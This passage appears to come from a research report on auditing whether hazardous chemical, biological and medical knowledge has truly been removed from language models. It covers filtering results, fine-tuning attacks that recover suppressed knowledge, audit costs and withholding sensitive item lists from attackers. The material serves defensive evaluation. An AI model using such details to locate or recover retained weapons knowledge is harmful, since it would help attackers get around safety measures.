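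Anthropic reports its verdicts as capability levels. For example, it treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having the capabilities in its CB-1 tier, which concerns making known chemical and biological weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company already assumes that several of its models can help people with basic training make such weapons, so its newer tests measure whether a model can replace experts. A developer that assumes a model has the knowledge doesn't need to count surviving facts, but the count matters if the developer claims the knowledge is gone.

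Reports on data filtering give less detail. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that reduced performance on a test of weapons knowledge by 33% relative to chance. A summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If chance is 25%, the score fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, which matches the reported 33%. These figures don't show which questions account for the change.

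O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that the companies reporting safety filtering did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or the precise effect. In November 2026, Reflection described the filtering for its Beam model in general terms. The filtering covered personal data and sexual content, and the company left detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

Research papers also use averages for their main results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining by alternating gradient ascent with ordinary training on filtered data. Bringing the model's loss on medical papers down to that of an unfiltered model then took an attacker more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. This is strong evidence that medical knowledge as a whole became harder to recover, but an average loss can't show whether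 a few facts came back much sooner.

Official guidance deals mostly with how to run a test. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to check that a test covers the relevant tasks, measure the parts of a capability separately and calculate whether there are enough items to detect an effect. Interpreting the results is outside its scope.

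The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to item-level analysis. In a February 2026 report, NIST fitted statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This gave estimates of each question's difficulty and better measures of uncertainty. Severity weights are less developed. In a report on a pilot testing programme, NIST (2025) says it intends to explore weighting indicators.

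### Cost and secrecy

Running the worked audit takes little compute. The three sets of results in the table require 9,600 short answers. Drawing 1,000 written answers for each of the 20 worst items adds 20,000, which would take about ten minutes to generate and score for a small model at the speed Reisizadeh and colleagues reported. Writing the questions costs far more than running the audit. Li and colleagues' benchmark cost roughly $50 a question, so the first form of each of the 400 items would cost about $20,000. The other seven forms, and the fresh ones, would cost less if a language model drafted them and experts only checked them. A reference model is the largest expense if nobody has already trained a suitable one, and an auditor without one has to rely on invented facts.

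The auditor can save money by testing broadly first and then concentrating on the items most likely to matter. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) does this for systems that call a language model many times in each run. It spreads a first batch of tests evenly, estimates which steps contribute most to the uncertainty in CVaR, and spends most of the remaining budget on those steps. It keeps testing the other steps at a low rate, because the first batch may have missed the source of the worst outcomes. A removal auditor should likewise ask fresh questions about some low-scoring items, since the model may retain a fact that the first eight forms did not elicit.

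An attacker could use a public list of intact items to learn what to ask and which answers to trust. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair them after release. McCaslin and colleagues propose leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. For the worked audit, the public version could contain the score distribution, the counts and intervals by severity, the results on the controls and planted facts, and one harmless example question. The auditor would have to merge very small categories, because listing "one intact item" under a narrow heading can reveal which fact it is.

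The developer needs the list to repair the model, but the auditor should withhold some of the questions because the forgetting that Paul and colleagues measured often didn't carry over to new questions about the same claim. After a repair, the auditor should retest the six items with questions the developer hasn't seen and also test a fresh sample from the rest of the subject.
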